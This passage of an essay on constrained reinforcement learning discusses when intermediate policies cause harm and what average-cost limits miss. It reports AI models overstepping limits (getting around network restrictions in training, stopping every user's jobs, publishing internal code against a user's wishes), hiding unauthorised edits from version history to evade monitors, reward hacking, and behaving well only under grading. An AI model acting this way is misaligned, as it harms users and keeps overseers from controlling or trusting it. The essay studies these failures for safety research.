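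Other differences have more ordinary causes. Anthropic found during training that its Claude 4 models were too willing to follow harmful system prompts (system prompts are a developer's standing instructions to a model). According to passages quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, one cause was that Anthropic had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with such prompts.

These cases show that intermediate policies can be less safe than the final one, or safer, but they don't show that a changing multiplier caused the difference. Unsafe behaviour that repeatedly rose and fell as the penalty changed would be evidence that it did. A weak penalty might still contribute indirectly by giving a policy time to discover an exploit that it later keeps. A researcher could test this by delaying the penalty by different amounts and recording when reward hacking begins.

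### When intermediate policies can cause harm

Spoor and colleagues advise focusing on choosing a good policy after training. This is reasonable for their simulated robots, because an unsafe intermediate policy harms nobody if it runs only in a simulator and the developer releases only a tested final model. The advice is less reasonable when intermediate policies act in the real world.

#### Learning on real equipment

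A drone that learns by flying can crash in any episode. Müller and colleagues point out that driving too cautiously in the next episode doesn't make up for having crashed into a wall. Swings around the limit are therefore harmful even if they cancel out on average and eventually die away. For such a system, avoiding the reward-first phase may be worthwhile even if return then increases more slowly.

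#### Training with access to live systems

Language models increasingly learn by using computers, and the barriers around those computers can fail. Anthropic reports in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model sometimes got around network restrictions during training and downloaded data that let it shortcut its task. It tried to get around the restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, or about 100 per million. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only for its task.

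Barriers can also fail by accident. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet. A training environment could have the same fault.

#### Internal use before release

Developers often use intermediate versions of a model internally. All the severe incidents in the Mythos Preview system card involved earlier versions of the model, some of which Anthropic's staff were already using. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped every user's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. Another published internal code on a public website against the user's wishes.

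Anthropic had tested these versions before releasing them. For the first time, it held back a model from internal use as an agent until a 24-hour safety check was complete. The check found no coherent harmful goals, but it missed the most worrying behaviours, which appeared only in monitored use. Anthropic says that the tests did not cover long working sessions well enough and that finding rare behaviours requires many transcripts.

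The final model behaved better, and Anthropic says the earlier versions predated some of its most effective training changes. These incidents are therefore good evidence that intermediate versions matter before release, but not evidence of an oscillating multiplier.

#### Stopping or resuming in the middle of a cycle

A developer may stop training because the budget runs out or a deadline arrives. If the constraint cost is still swinging evenly around its limit, the last policy has about a 50% chance of exceeding that limit. An accurate test of that exact policy would reveal a large violation, so this case is dangerous mainly when testing is weak.

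Resuming training can also push a policy past its limit. Suppose the policy in the worked example has settled at x = 1 with λ = 1, and an engineer saves the policy but not the multiplier. If training resumes with λ = 0 and α = 4, x climbs to 1.36, as it did after the policy first reached its limit. The engineer should therefore save the multiplier and any running totals along with the policy.

The assumption that the final model has passed a meaningful test can also be wrong. nostalgebraist objects in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that developers run the same evaluations on many versions of a model and use the results to guide training until most of them pass. Any released model will then pass, but passing is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Tests that were not used to guide training would be more convincing.

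### What a limit on average cost leaves out

Even a policy that meets its limit at every step can cause rare, severe harm. If costs can't be negative, a limit of d on the average cost per episode allows a cost of M or more in up to d/M of episodes. With a limit of 25, a disaster with a cost of 1,000 could happen in 2.5% of episodes if the rest had no cost.

Safety scores for language models can leave even more room for harmful answers, because some cost models give safe answers negative scores. Suppose 95 safe answers have a cost of −1 each and five harmful ones have a cost of 19 each. The average is zero, so the policy meets a limit of zero. The policy could even make the harmful answers worse and still meet the limit by slightly lowering the scores of the safe ones.

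Assigning a much higher cost to disasters solves this in principle but makes training less stable. With a cost limit of 25, keeping disasters below one in a million episodes would require a cost of 25 million per disaster. At that rate, about 999 out of 1,000 batches of 1,000 episodes would contain no disaster. A batch with one would have an average cost of about 25,000, which would raise λ by about 250 with a step size of 0.01. If the policy then had no cost, λ would fall by only 0.25 per update and take about 1,000 updates to come back down. One rare event could therefore cause a long loss of capability. Capping λ would limit the jump, but it would also limit the response to the disaster.

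An average can also improve while the worst outcomes become more serious. Anthropic rated Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model on almost every measure, but judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. The model took reckless actions less often than its predecessors, but its greater abilities made those actions more harmful. A cost function that counted incidents but ignored their severity would have shown only the improvement.

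All of this assumes that the cost measures what it should, which it may not. In He et al.'s experiments with Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent reduced cheating to 0.6%, the lowest rate of any method, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the questions with misleading hints correctly. Without hints, its accuracy fell from 46.8% to 39.5%. This model would rank as the safest under a cost that counted only cheating, despite these losses in accuracy.

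A capable model can also hide evidence of its violations. An earlier version of Mythos Preview edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's version history, so a monitor that read only that history would have missed the violation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that repeated training against an imperfect evaluator can turn a single shortcut into a general strategy of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards.

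A policy that behaves well only where it expects a grader would be hard to correct with a multiplier, because its measured cost during training can be as low as that of a policy that behaves well everywhere. The multiplier then settles or falls, and the cost constraint gives the policy no reason to change. Højmark and colleagues warn that if developers do catch and penalise bad behaviour, the model may only learn more about what graders reward and keep the same underlying preferences.
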